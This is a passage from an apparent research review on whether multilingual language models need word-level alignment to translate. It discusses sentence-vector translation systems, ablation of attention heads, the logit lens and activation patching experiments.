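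A single vector is therefore enough to match a strong system with full access, at least for translation into English. These figures do not show how much the restriction reduces translation quality, because OmniSONAR and NLLB differ in training data, size and starting point. A fairer comparison would continue training OmniSONAR's first stage with full access for as long as the restricted version was trained. OmniSONAR's advantage is much larger on Bible verses in 1,560 languages, where it scores 41.3 against Gemma's 26.3, but this reflects the many languages it was trained on. A decoder trained on the English Bible may also be able to rebuild a verse from its gist.

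Janeiro and colleagues examined what makes a new language easy to add, using 1,420 languages. The best predictor of translation quality was how many tokens the tokeniser splits a sentence into, while the best predictor for sentence search was the amount of training text in the language. This seemed to fit the vocabulary reading of the claim, but changing the vocabulary directly had much less effect. Increasing it from 8,000 to 512,000 entries shortened the average Bible verse from 73 tokens to 47 but raised chrF only from 37.5 to 38.2. The number of tokens probably reflects other properties of a language, such as complicated word forms.

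Another experiment added a loss that pulls matching tokens together. Word alignment can be measured in OmniSONAR because its encoder still produces a hidden state for each token before pooling. Over 14 language pairs, the alignment error rate at the last layer was .283 for XLM-R and .167 for OmniSONAR, even though OmniSONAR was not explicitly trained on word pairs. The extra loss lowered OmniSONAR's error rate to .164, and its translation score fell from 63.4 to 63.0. This is weak evidence against the importance of word alignment, because alignment barely improved, a second loss kept the sentence vectors close to their old values, and the decoder received only those vectors.

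### Answering questions from sentence vectors

Janeiro and colleagues also tested understanding. They trained a classifier on the OmniSONAR vectors of French SIB-200 sentences to predict each sentence's topic, then applied it to 199 other languages. On average, it was 99.4 per cent as accurate in those languages as in French.

Spectrum, built for longer texts, represents each sentence of a passage as one vector. An added network processes the sequence of vectors, and a Llama 3.2 3B decoder attends to the result while it answers a question in English. Spectrum was trained only on English text. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on passages or sentences in many languages. The Belebele questions and answer options were in English.

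| | Belebele | SIB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, reading tokens | 53.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading tokens | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Spectrum, reading sentence vectors | 61.9 | 80.0 |

Spectrum had some advantages over the Llama models, including 6.5 billion extra parameters and training on reading-comprehension data and the English part of SIB-200. The SIB-200 gap is therefore hard to interpret, but the Belebele score shows that a decoder can answer questions about a passage without seeing its words, though it can still look at one sentence at a time. On a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Spectrum beat its own Llama decoder by nearly ten points in less-resourced languages but did somewhat worse in English, which Llama reads well.

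These systems can thus still translate and answer from a single sentence vector. The results do not show the expected pattern, in which translation collapses but understanding stays intact.

### LLINK and exact details

Agarwal and Gupta (2025), in *Languages Are Modalities*, applied the idea to Khmer, which Llama's tokeniser splits badly; one sentence took 16 tokens in English and 104 in Khmer. Their method, LLINK, passes the Khmer text through XLM-R and averages the hidden states into one vector. A small network learns to map this vector close to Llama 3.2 1B's hidden state at a reserved position in a prompt containing the English translation. In a second stage, LLINK expands the vector into eight "slots", which take the place of tokens in the prompt, and adapts Llama to use them. Training penalises the model if it does better without the slots than with them. All eight slots come from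 the same vector, so they give the decoder more positions to attend to but no more information about the sentence.

LLINK found the right English sentence among 1,024 candidates for 45.0 per cent of Khmer sentences, compared with 10.4 per cent for a Llama model trained directly on Khmer text. A larger Llama model also judged the answers, using the human translation as a reference. Excluding ties, it rated LLINK's answer above the original Llama's in 81.3 per cent of cases and above the directly trained model's in 63.6 per cent.

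LLINK beat the original Llama in 76.2 per cent of decided cases on question answering and 86.3 per cent on a mixed group of tasks that included translation, summaries and titles. This contradicts Agarwal and Gupta's statement that the gains were largest on question answering. The result for translation can't be separated from the rest of the group, and the original model was easy to beat because it often failed to produce usable English.

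When asked about a capacity of 30 MW, LLINK answered 1.5 kW, while the original Llama got it right. In other answers, LLINK gave a fee of $50 as $5, a distance of 25 kilometres as about 10 miles, and a construction date of 1985 as the 1980s. In translation, it turned a sentence about four crafts to play with into a remark about the variety of games available. LLINK lost exact details in both tasks, so its errors separate tasks that need the gist from tasks that need a particular word or number, rather than translation from question answering.

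Multilingual encoders place 30 MW and 1.5 kW close together, and their training is a more likely reason than the one Agarwal and Gupta suggest, that the encoders represent numbers on a logarithmic scale. Even on that scale the two are far apart, since 30 MW is 20,000 times 1.5 kW. XLM-R was never trained to produce a vector from which a decoder could rebuild the sentence, and LLINK's first stage rewards only closeness to the right English sentence. When Janeiro and colleagues trained OmniSONAR with a contrastive loss alone, 16.2 per cent of searches failed when the candidates included altered copies. Adding a translation loss cut this to 9.0 per cent. A vector that has to support translation evidently keeps more of the details that distinguish similar sentences.

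### Words inside the vector

The main objection to all these tests is that a sentence vector also encodes which words the sentence contains. To measure this, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, chose 1,000 mid-frequency words and collected sentences that each contained exactly one of them. A probe then had to identify that word from the sentence vector. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand tries.

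The probe was right 91.6 per cent of the time when the vector was a plain average of word vectors, and 41 to 58 per cent of the time for encoders trained to translate through one vector. These figures may understate what the vectors hold. The probe was right only 17 to 23 per cent of the time for an encoder trained to copy its input, although copying requires storing the words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the encoder stored them in a form too complicated for the probe to read. Spectrum's designers tested for words more directly, by training a decoder to rebuild English documents from their sentence vectors. It scored 99.7 BLEU on documents that averaged 6,725 characters.

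The probe results also complicate the claim that understanding does not need words. Among more than 40 kinds of sentence vector, the ones from which the probe best recovered words also tended to do better on every classification, inference and similarity test. This may be because many of these tests are easy to pass by noticing particular words.

A single-vector system therefore removes the decoder's access to separate source words, but not the words themselves. Its success counts against the strictest mechanism reading, on which a decoder must look up each source word to translate. The hidden-state reading remains possible, because the encoder may align words closely before it pools them. The system's success also doesn't show that models with full access translate without word links. SONAR's decoder had to learn to translate without attending to separate source words because it receives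 only the sentence vector, while a model such as Llama can still attend to "fast" when it writes "rapide".

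## Switching off the attention heads that link words

Unlike SONAR and OmniSONAR, decoders such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma can attend to individual source words when they translate. To test whether they depend on this ability, researchers *ablate* (remove) the attention heads that seem to link words and see what the model can no longer do. If translation relies on these links and understanding does not, ablation should make translation worse without affecting understanding.

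### Ways to switch off a head

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Each head adds a list of numbers to the hidden state of every token. *Zero ablation* replaces those numbers with zeros, which can do more harm than losing the head's information would. Suppose one of the numbers always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, and only the variation around 5 carries information about the source word. The later layers have adapted to receiving about 5, so a 0 may disrupt them whatever the task. *Mean ablation* replaces each number with its average over many texts, here 5, and so removes only the variation. But the average keeps any information those texts share, such as the fact that they are all translation prompts.

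Researchers can also interfere with the scores that determine a head's attention weights. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, describe setting every score in a head to minus one billion to bring all its weights close to zero. But the weights depend only on the differences between scores, so equal scores produce equal weights. With 100 tokens, each would get a weight of .01, and the head would add an average of all 100 instead of nothing. Their software may differ from their formula, but if it doesn't, their "masked" heads were still adding noise.

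Removing the same number of random heads, the usual control, can also lower accuracy. When Patel and colleagues masked 25 random heads in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on the maths problems in MGSM fell from 73.2 to 69.2 per cent in English, but from 48.0 to 27.2 per cent in Swahili. With 50 random heads masked, average accuracy over four languages fell from 60.7 to 42.0 per cent. Accuracy in a model's weaker languages can therefore appear to depend on particular heads when it is only easier to disrupt.

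Ablation can also miss a head that matters. If two heads both fetch "fast", removing one may change nothing, even though the model was using that head.

### The Translation Score

A model's attention as a whole shows little sign of word matching. *Salute the Classic* describes the attention of a Llama 2 model trained to translate, averaged over all 32 layers. When the model translated the German "Heute gehe ich in den Park" as "Today, I'm going to the park", the English tokens tended to attend to the same German token, "in". A few heads could still match words precisely without this showing in the average.

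To find token alignment heads, Liu and colleagues therefore scored each head separately. Their *Translation Score* is the share of output tokens for which a head's strongest attention falls on the matching source token:

Translation Score = (number of output tokens whose match gets the head's strongest attention) / (number of output tokens that have a match).

Suppose a model is translating "The fast train is late" as "Le train rapide est en retard", and "late" is the match for both "en" and "retard". A head that attends most to "The", "train", "fast", "is", "is" and "late" as the model writes the six French tokens has the right source word for every token except "en", so it scores 5/6, or .83. A head that always attends most to "late" would score 2/6 without matching words at all, so a score is informative only if it is high over many sentences.

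*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses this score in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system must determine whether it has received enough speech to write the next word. Its developers scored every head in a Gemma model and kept the best eight for each language pair. These heads were concentrated in a limited region of the later layers.

To calculate the score, researchers need to know which tokens match, and they usually get the matches from another language model, which makes mistakes. When Patel and colleagues, who use a very similar score, had a person check 50 English–Chinese examples, only 67 per cent of the model's links were right. The errors seem to have little effect on which heads score highest. When Patel and colleagues obtained the links from a different model, the top 25 heads were the same for English, and 23 of the 25 were the same for Chinese.

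A head can score highly without attending mainly to the source sentence. In 78 test cases, about 17 per cent of the Gemma heads' attention went to the source and 81 per cent to other parts of the prompt. A high score also does not show that the head's output affects the translation, so Liu and colleagues removed the heads as well.

### Removing the token alignment heads

Liu and colleagues found token alignment heads in every model they studied. These heads were a small fraction of the total, and largely the same ones were active in different language pairs. Removing them sharply lowered translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

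Switching off the attention heads that link source words to output words shows that they matter for the translation itself. This is the most direct support for the claim that translation depends on word correspondences, at least as a claim about mechanism.

Because the same heads work across many language pairs, they probably compare what the model is about to express with what each source token means, in terms that the languages share. A stored list of English–French word pairs would be useless for translating Chinese into German. Close hidden states for translated words might make it easier to compare meanings, so word-level alignment could help the heads link words. Removing heads does not test this, and researchers would instead have to change the word-level alignment and see whether the Translation Scores changed.

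The evidence is weaker for the other half of the claim, which predicts that removing the heads lowers scores on understanding tests no more than removing random heads would. Liu and colleagues report that removing the heads harmed translation disproportionately but had a varied impact on other multilingual tasks, so scores on some understanding tests could have dropped a good deal.

Liu and colleagues also followed the heads through the model's original training. The number of heads grew rapidly, levelled off, and then fell as training pruned some of them. The researchers also used the heads to select multilingual training text, and found that training on this text could improve the model's translation. This fits the idea that the heads matter, but the method may have picked out text that contains translations, which would help a model learn to translate whether or not the heads matter.

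### Heads chosen for their effect on the translation

Brinton and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the output and ignored where their attention went. Their prompt contained two example translations and then a source sentence. They recorded how probable the model found the correct translation r, then replaced the source sentence with an unrelated one and recorded the probability of r again. The difference,

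M = log p(r | right source) − log p(r | wrong source),

shows how far the model relies on the source when it judges r. To measure one head's contribution, they took its output from the run with the wrong source, put it into the run with the right one, and estimated how much M would change. They made this swap only at the last token of the prompt, the colon after the name of the target language.

They repeated the procedure for all 56 translation directions among eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Most of the strongest heads ranked near the top in every direction, as Liu and colleagues also found for theirs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten strongest heads were all in layers 13 and 14. The strongest changed the log-probability of the correct translation by 1.08 on average, or about a factor of three in probability.

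Brinton and colleagues then took the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation into each language and replaced their outputs with averages. BLEU fell in all eight target languages, in both Llama and Aya, about twice as much as when they did the same to ten random heads from the same layers. On GlobalMMLU, the gap between the model's probability for the correct answer and for a wrong one also shrank more than it did with random heads. They conclude that the heads carry out computations that other tasks share, and are not selective for translation.

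Their results on grammar are less clear. The table gives the change in the margin between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences on MultiBLiMP, averaged over the eight languages.

| | Margin before ablation | Ten heads that favour correct translations | Random control | Ten heads that favour wrong translations | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.64 | −.092 | −.069 | +.179 | −.006 |
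| Aya 23 8B | 7.08 | −.026 | −.045 | +.072 | −.024 |

Removing the helpful heads reduced Llama's margin by about 1 per cent, little more than removing random heads did, and reduced Aya's by less than removing random heads did. Brinton and colleagues point out that the margin fell in all eight languages for both models, but this is weak evidence that the heads have a role in grammar, because removing random heads caused a fall about as large or larger. Removing the heads that favour wrong translations had the clearest effect. It improved the model's judgement of grammar in every language, by far more than removing random heads did. Translation and grammar therefore seem to share some components that hinder both.

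### Heads for the language and heads for the meaning

A translation has to be in the right language and have the right meaning. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for separate attention heads that handle each requirement in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They studied translation both into and out of English for ten languages, from French to Wolof.

They started from a prompt with five example translations and no instructions, and spoiled the examples in two ways. In one version, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so the model could not tell which language to use. In the other, they were in the right language but had nothing to do with their source sentences, so the model could not tell that its job was to translate. For each head, Lasnier and colleagues inserted its average output from the intact prompts into a spoiled one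 and measured

Δ = log p(correct next token, with the inserted output) − log p(correct next token, without it).

If the insertion raises the probability of the right token from .1 to .4, Δ is 1.39. The paper calls heads that repaired the first kind of damage *language heads* and heads that repaired the second kind *translation heads*.

In each case, only five to ten heads stood out, and they were largely the same in every direction. To compare the two groups, Lasnier and colleagues took the top 5 per cent of heads for each in Gemma 3 12B and divided the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one. The result was .13, so the groups are mostly separate, with about 23 per cent of each list also appearing in the other.

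Next, the researchers removed the examples and gave the model only a sentence, with no indication that it should translate. While the model wrote, they added the average outputs of about 1 per cent of the heads from each group, the translation heads and the language heads. Gemma 3 12B then translated out of English with an average BLEU of 34.9, compared with 37.5 when it saw five examples. When they added only the translation heads' outputs, the model translated an English sentence about carbon emissions into Chinese instead of French. When they added only the language heads' outputs, it answered a sentence about a naval blockade with just "Vrai" ("True"). However, in three of the five published examples, the language heads alone produced a full French translation, so the two groups' roles partly overlap.

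The effect of removing heads depended on the direction of translation. Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma an explicit instruction to translate and set the heads' outputs to zero. When Gemma translated out of English, removing 1 per cent of the heads from the language group made it switch between languages within a sentence, and its scores collapsed. Removing translation heads lowered the scores more gradually, as the model often repeated the source sentence and also produced poor translations. When Gemma translated into English, it kept to English whichever heads they removed, but removing the translation heads severely damaged quality. They attribute the difference to Gemma's mostly English training, which makes English its default.

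To copy "The fast train is late", a model still has to find each word in the source and write it in turn. A model that falls back to copying has therefore kept some way of linking its output to the source, but has lost the signal to change the words into another language. The translation heads seem to provide that signal.

Two other studies found heads that help to choose the language. *Focusing on Language* (2025) reports language-specific heads in Aya, Llama and Mistral models, and describes them as steering the model towards the target language and reducing output in the wrong one. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) examines the translation of single words between Chinese and English using path patching, which changes a head's output and tracks the effect along chosen routes through the model. It distinguishes three kinds of head. *Source heads* attend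 to the word being translated, *indicator heads* attend to cues such as the name of the target language, and *positional heads* spread their attention evenly.

Lasnier and colleagues tested the heads that this study ranked highest for English–Chinese in Llama 2. In their test, four of the top five were language heads and the eighth was a translation head. The top-ranked head had almost no effect. For single words, much of what looks like translation may be choosing the language.

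### Why the studies find different heads

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the token alignment heads of Liu and colleagues in a small Qwen model and found that none were among the heads their own method had identified. They attribute this to the different aims of the two methods, and the design of their prompts accounts for the result. Both kinds of spoiled prompt changed the example translations but not the test sentence, so a head that attends to "fast" when the model is producing "rapide" reads the same source sentence in the intact and spoiled prompts. Replacing its output in the spoiled prompt with its output from the intact one therefore repairs little.

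The averaging is further evidence of this. Lasnier and colleagues make a model translate by adding an average output taken over many different sentences. They add the same numbers whatever the sentence, so those numbers can only carry a general instruction, not the fact that this sentence is about a fast train. Their other results fit this. The average from one pair of languages worked almost as well for another, except when Wolof was involved, and a single example translation in the prompt was enough to identify the heads. Something else in the model still has to supply the words, and token alignment heads are good candidates.

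Brinton and colleagues did the reverse. They kept the examples and changed the source sentence, so their method finds heads that carry the sentence's content. But they looked only at the colon before the translation begins, and a head that links "fast" to "rapide" acts later, after the model has written "Le train". They acknowledge that they miss computations at other positions. The heads they found probably gather what the source sentence is about before the model starts writing. A multiple-choice question requires much the same thing, because the model has to gather the question's content before it picks an answer. It would not be surprising if these heads served both tasks and token alignment heads served mainly translation.

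The method of removing the heads could also have affected the comparison. Brinton and colleagues describe replacing each head's output with its average over translation prompts. In a translation test, that average preserves any general signal to translate, which limits the damage. If they used the same average in multiple-choice questions, they would have added a signal to translate to a task that involves no translation, and that alone could lower the scores. Lasnier and colleagues showed that such averages can change what a model does. Using averages from multiple-choice prompts for the multiple-choice test would rule this out.

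Brinton and colleagues removed ten heads, about 1 per cent of those in Llama, and found in three languages that the damage grew steadily as they removed more. So a study that removes 30 heads may report a larger fall than one that removes ten, even if the heads have the same function. Comparing each result with its own random control is safer than comparing the falls directly.

By that standard, the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. In both, removing the chosen heads harmed translation more than removing random ones did, and it also affected at least one other task. Brinton and colleagues also scored multiple-choice questions by margin, which is more sensitive than accuracy.

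### Word links in tasks without translation

Patel and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the claim. They looked for heads that link words across languages and then tested the model on tasks in a single language.

To find the attention heads that link words across languages, the researchers hid a sentence in a long English text, such as one saying that the best thing to do in Beijing is to walk in Chaoyang Park. They then asked about it in another language, such as German. While the model wrote its German answer, they counted how often each head's strongest attention fell on the English token that matched the German token being written. To find the heads for English answers, they hid a Chinese sentence instead. They call the heads that scored highest *retrieval-transition heads*. For comparison, they identified *retrieval heads*, which find the hidden sentence when it is in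 the same language as the answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only two of the top 15 heads for English were in both groups.

They masked the top 25 heads of each kind and had the models reason step by step before answering. Each question and its answer were in the same language. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU-ProX has multiple-choice questions that require several steps of reasoning, while in MLQA and XQuAD the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage.

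| | No heads masked | 25 random heads | 25 retrieval heads | 25 retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (accuracy) | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| MMLU-ProX (accuracy) | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| MLQA (F1) | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| XQuAD (F1) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

Masking the heads that link words across languages reduced performance most on every test, although none of the tests required translation. Performance fell in English too, with Llama's accuracy on the English maths problems dropping from 73.2 to 3.6 per cent. If these heads only matched words with their translations, the English results should hardly have changed.

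Patel and colleagues explain this by proposing that a multilingual model reasons in an internal form close to English and that retrieval-transition heads convert the result into the language of the answer. That explanation fits English poorly, because answers in English should need the least conversion. A simpler possibility is that these heads find the earlier token that matters for the next one, whatever its language. A model needs that ability for nearly every word when it translates, and also when it has to reuse a number from the previous line of its own working.

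Nobody has checked whether retrieval-transition heads and token alignment heads are the same. The two are defined in almost the same way, but Patel and colleagues used a low threshold, counting any head that scored .01 or more. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only 3 to 8 per cent of heads scored above .1. They also used only three hidden sentences. Some of the 25 heads may therefore do other things most of the time.

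The collapse in scores is also weaker evidence of lost understanding than it seems, because many wrong answers came from a model that could no longer write properly. Patel and colleagues had another model classify Qwen's failures on questions it had answered correctly before either group of heads was masked. In German MMLU-ProX, with retrieval-transition heads masked, 64 per cent of the failures were incoherent text, such as endless repetition, compared with 13 per cent with retrieval heads masked. In one German maths question, Qwen correctly judged one statement false and the other true, then repeated itself until it ran out of space without choosing an answer. A person who checked 50 of the classifications agreed with 39.

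A fairer test of understanding would leave out the written reasoning and compare the probabilities of the answer options, as Brinton and colleagues did. Llama's German results suggest that the outcome could be very different. Masking retrieval-transition heads cut its accuracy on MMLU-ProX from 30.9 to 2.4 per cent, but the model could still read German well enough to find answers in passages, with scores falling only from 36.8 to 34.4 on MLQA and from 31.1 to 29.4 on XQuAD.

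### How much of the difference is length

Differences in output length can make the same damage look selective. When Patel and colleagues masked retrieval-transition heads, Llama kept 76 per cent of its original score on MLQA and 11 per cent on MGSM. The same damage per token could produce both results, even if the heads do not specialise in mathematics. Suppose that masking leaves each output token with a .947 chance of surviving unharmed and that an answer needs all its tokens. A five-token answer would survive with a probability of .947⁵, or .76, and a 40-token worked solution with a probability of .947⁴⁰, or .11.

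This is only a rough model, but masking random heads produced a milder version of the same pattern. Masking 25 of them lowered Llama's score on the math benchmark MGSM by almost nine points but did not lower its scores on MLQA or XQuAD.

A translation of a FLORES sentence usually takes 20 tokens or more, so the finding that removing token alignment heads harms translation disproportionately is open to the same objection. The random control does not rule it out, because removing random heads did little damage to translation, which left little for length to increase. A better control would be a set of heads whose removal lowers translation scores by the same amount but whose attention does not follow the matching words. If removing those heads harmed understanding more than removing token alignment heads did, length could not be the reason.

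In their one comparison with outputs of about equal length, Brinton and colleagues also ran their procedure on prompts where the model had to repeat a sentence in its original language. For the ten strongest heads in Llama, the average effect on the log-probability of the correct output was .67 for translation and .09 for repetition. The heads therefore matter much more when the language changes. This supports a special role in translation, even though Brinton and colleagues emphasise what the heads share with other tasks.

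The comparison has two weaknesses. The heads were chosen because they had large effects on translation, which favours translation in the comparison. Also, a model that is copying can find each next word by looking for the word it has just written, so copying may depend mostly on heads that act later in the output, which the test at the colon would miss.

### The missing reverse case

Even if removing token alignment heads clearly harmed translation more than understanding, that would be a single dissociation, which a difference in difficulty between the tasks could explain. A double dissociation would also require heads whose removal harms understanding more than translation. None of these studies reports such heads, and most could not have found them, because Liu, Brinton, Lasnier and their colleagues selected only heads that matter to translation.

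The retrieval heads of Patel and colleagues are the best candidates so far. They find facts in text that is in the same language as the answer, most of the strongest ones are not retrieval-transition heads, and masking them lowers scores on reading and reasoning. But Patel and colleagues did not test translation. If masking retrieval heads harmed Belebele scores more than masking token alignment heads did, but harmed FLORES translations less, a difference in overall damage could not explain both results. If it harmed translations just as much, finding the right earlier token would more likely be a general skill that translation relies on unusually heavily.

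## Copying internal states between languages

Researchers can copy a hidden state from a model's processing of text in one language into its processing of text in another. If the model then behaves as it would have with the original state, it can use that information whichever language it came from. Similarity scores cannot show this, because two hidden states can be similar and still affect the output differently.

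The first of these experiments followed up a puzzling result from a simpler tool, the logit lens.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A decoder stores an output vector for every entry in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it takes the dot product of the last layer's hidden state with each output vector and converts the scores into probabilities. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this step to an earlier one, which is the *logit lens*. If h is the hidden state at some layer and u(t) is the output vector of token t, the lens gives

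p(t) = exp(u(t) · h) / Σ exp(u(x) · h),

where x runs over the whole vocabulary. Many models also rescale h first.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "fast" with the output vector (1, −1, 0) and "rapide" with (1, 1, 0). A middle-layer hidden state of (2, −1, 5) gives "fast" a score of 3 and "rapide" a score of 1, which become probabilities of .88 and .12. If the later layers change the state to (2, 1.5, 0), the probabilities become .05 and .95. Viewed through the lens, the model seems to represent the English word first and then switch to French.

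The 5 in the middle-layer state does not affect the result because both output vectors have a 0 in that position. The lens misses any information in directions that the output vectors do not use, even if later layers depend on it.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur" ("flower"). The last layer ranked the Chinese word for "flower" first, but middle layers ranked the English word first. Across 353 prompts with French, German or Russian words, neither the Chinese nor the English answer had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and fell again, and that of the Chinese word rose sharply in the last five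 layers. The pattern was similar when Llama filled in a missing word in a Chinese text, so the English-like stage is not specific to translation.

Wendler and colleagues considered it too literal to say that Llama translates everything into English first. They measured how closely the hidden states of the largest model pointed along the directions of the output vectors. On a scale where a typical output vector scores 100 per cent, the states stayed at about 20 per cent until layer 70 of 80 and then rose to 30. The lens therefore could not show most of what the middle layers held. Wendler and colleagues proposed that these layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because Llama was trained on so much English.

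The lens also shows whichever output vectors are nearest, which need not be English. In *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025), when Llama 2 translated the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi, the lens sometimes showed pieces of the Hindi word "darwaza" in Roman letters at layers 20 to 29. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cautions that training does not prepare middle layers to be read this way, so the probabilities can be unreliable, especially in early layers. The title of *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) raises the possibility that the English stage is a product of the tool.

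Like a probe, the lens shows what a researcher can extract from a hidden state, but the researcher has to change the state to learn how the model uses it.

### Copying a word into another prompt

*Activation patching* uses two runs of the same model. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a recipient prompt and overwrites one of its hidden states with one from the donor:

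h(recipient, position i, layer j) ← h(donor, position k, layer j).

The model computes the remaining layers as usual, so any change in the output comes from the copied state.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts for translating single words, with five worked examples in each prompt. In one pair, Llama 2 7B translates the German word for "book" into Italian in the donor prompt and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the recipient prompt. They first copied the hidden state of the last token from the donor prompt to the recipient prompt, one layer at a time.

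| Layer of the copy | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying a state at layer 12 changes the output language but not the concept, while copying one from about layer 17 changes both. The model therefore seems to determine the output language before the concept.

To move the concept without the language, Dumas and colleagues instead replaced the hidden state at the end of the French word with the one from the end of the German word, at a chosen layer and every later layer. Llama now gave the Chinese word for "book", as long as the copying began no later than layer 15. In later layers, the information needed from the word had already reached the end of the prompt.

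The model had turned the state of a German word, from a prompt about Italian, into Chinese. This could mean that the state holds a concept that any language can use. It could also mean that the state holds the German word as such and that Llama has a separate route from German to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. They took the states for "book" from donor prompts with five different input languages and copied in the average. If each state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l, the average is

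c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5,

which keeps the concept whole and blurs only the language. If the two were inseparable, the average would be a jumble that no route from a single language could handle. In fact, the Chinese word for "book" became more probable than with a single donor. Averaging helped in the other models they tested too, including Llama 2 70B.

Some of the improvement may not come from better translation. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used 398 concepts and scored whole words, where Dumas and colleagues had scored only the first token. From early in training, copying in averaged states worked as well as ordinary translation, or better, for most language pairs. But when Körner and colleagues read the outputs, they found that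 some of the gains had other causes. Without the copied states, the model copied the French "coin" ("corner") into English as "coin", and it translated "femme" as "woman" where the test expected "wife". States from other languages can settle such cases. Polish, for instance, has separate words for a woman and a wife. The model could not use the average unless the languages shared a space, so the results still support shared concepts, but the size of the gain is a poor measure of how well the words align.

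Dumas and colleagues also copied the averaged states into prompts for definitions instead of translations. Llama's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. The same states thus worked for both translation and a task that depends on meaning, which is evidence against the idea that aligned words matter only for translation. But defining a word is a narrow test of understanding, and the concepts were simple things that people can draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that have no counterpart in most languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

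### Right inside, wrong on output

A model may have a concept and still fail to produce the word for it. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to estimate how often this happens. Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B translated 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs).

They read off the best guess at each layer and compared it with lists of translations, including synonyms, in all 36 languages. A word counts as solved internally if the guess at any layer before the last matches a translation in any language except the source language. It counts as right at the output only if the final answer matches a translation in the target language. The share of failures that they attribute to the output stage is

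(words solved internally − words right at the output) / words wrong at the output.

Suppose a model solves 75 of 100 words internally and gets 35 right at the output. Of the 65 it gets wrong, it solved about 40 (75 − 35) internally, or 62 per cent. The subtraction works because the models had also solved more than 90 per cent of their correct answers internally.

This share was above one half in 65 per cent of the language pairs for Aya and 78 per cent for Llama. It was highest for target languages with little training text, and reached 91 per cent when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. Aya did much worse with Telugu, which it does not officially support. It solved only about a quarter of the words internally, so most of its failures came from not understanding the input.

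English accounted for 48.5 per cent of the correct internal guesses in Llama and 30.7 per cent in Aya. Most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of training text, so even the lens results do not suggest that the models pass through English alone. The target language appeared mainly in the last four layers or so. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a similarly late split in another model, where candidate words in different languages separated only in the top third of the layers.

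The counting method makes it easier for a word to count as correct inside the model than at the output, because an internal match can occur in any of up to nine layers and 35 languages, while the output has only one chance to be right. To find out how many matches are luck, a researcher could score the same guesses against the translations of a different word. The lists of correct answers came from Google Translate, and if they omit a good Marathi synonym, the method records a translation failure that did not happen. The method can also undercount internal matches. When a word has several tokens, the lens reads each one after the tokens that the last layer has already written, so a middle layer that would have produced a different word may be unable to complete it.

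Even with these doubts, the gap is wide enough to suggest that small models often understand a word they cannot translate. This supports a difference between translation and understanding, but it does not show that word correspondences are the cause. A model that has the concept "flower" but lacks the Marathi word for it would also fail to write that word in an original Marathi sentence, where there is no source word to match. Bafna and colleagues studied only single words because it is much harder to define a correct internal answer for a whole sentence.

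### Word order in short sentences

Translating a sentence requires deciding which word to translate next as well as how to translate it. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds the decision about which word comes next to the patching experiments. The recipient prompt contains "I saw the green car" and the start of its French translation, "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be "voiture" ("car"). The donor prompt contains "I saw the red chair" and the start of its Dutch translation, where the next word should be "rode" ("red") because Dutch puts the adjective before the noun.

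When the last token's state is copied from a donor prompt into a French prompt about a green car, the next word shows which of the donor's properties have carried over. "Verte" ("green") is still French and still describes the green car, but the adjective now comes first, so only the word order has changed. "Groene", the Dutch for "green", shows that the language has changed too, and "rode" ("red") shows that the content has as well. In Llama 3 8B, the next word changed from "voiture" ("car") to "verte" at layer 14, to "groene" at layer 17 and to "rode" at layer 19.

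The table shows the largest rise in the probability of each kind of word, averaged over many language combinations in a set of 197 noun phrases. The layer where each rise occurred is in brackets.

| | Donor's word order only | Word order and language | Word order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | .02 (7) | .12 (12) | .23 (19) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | .10 (11) | .52 (19) | .65 (31) |
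| Llama 3 8B | .09 (14) | .21 (16) | .55 (25) |

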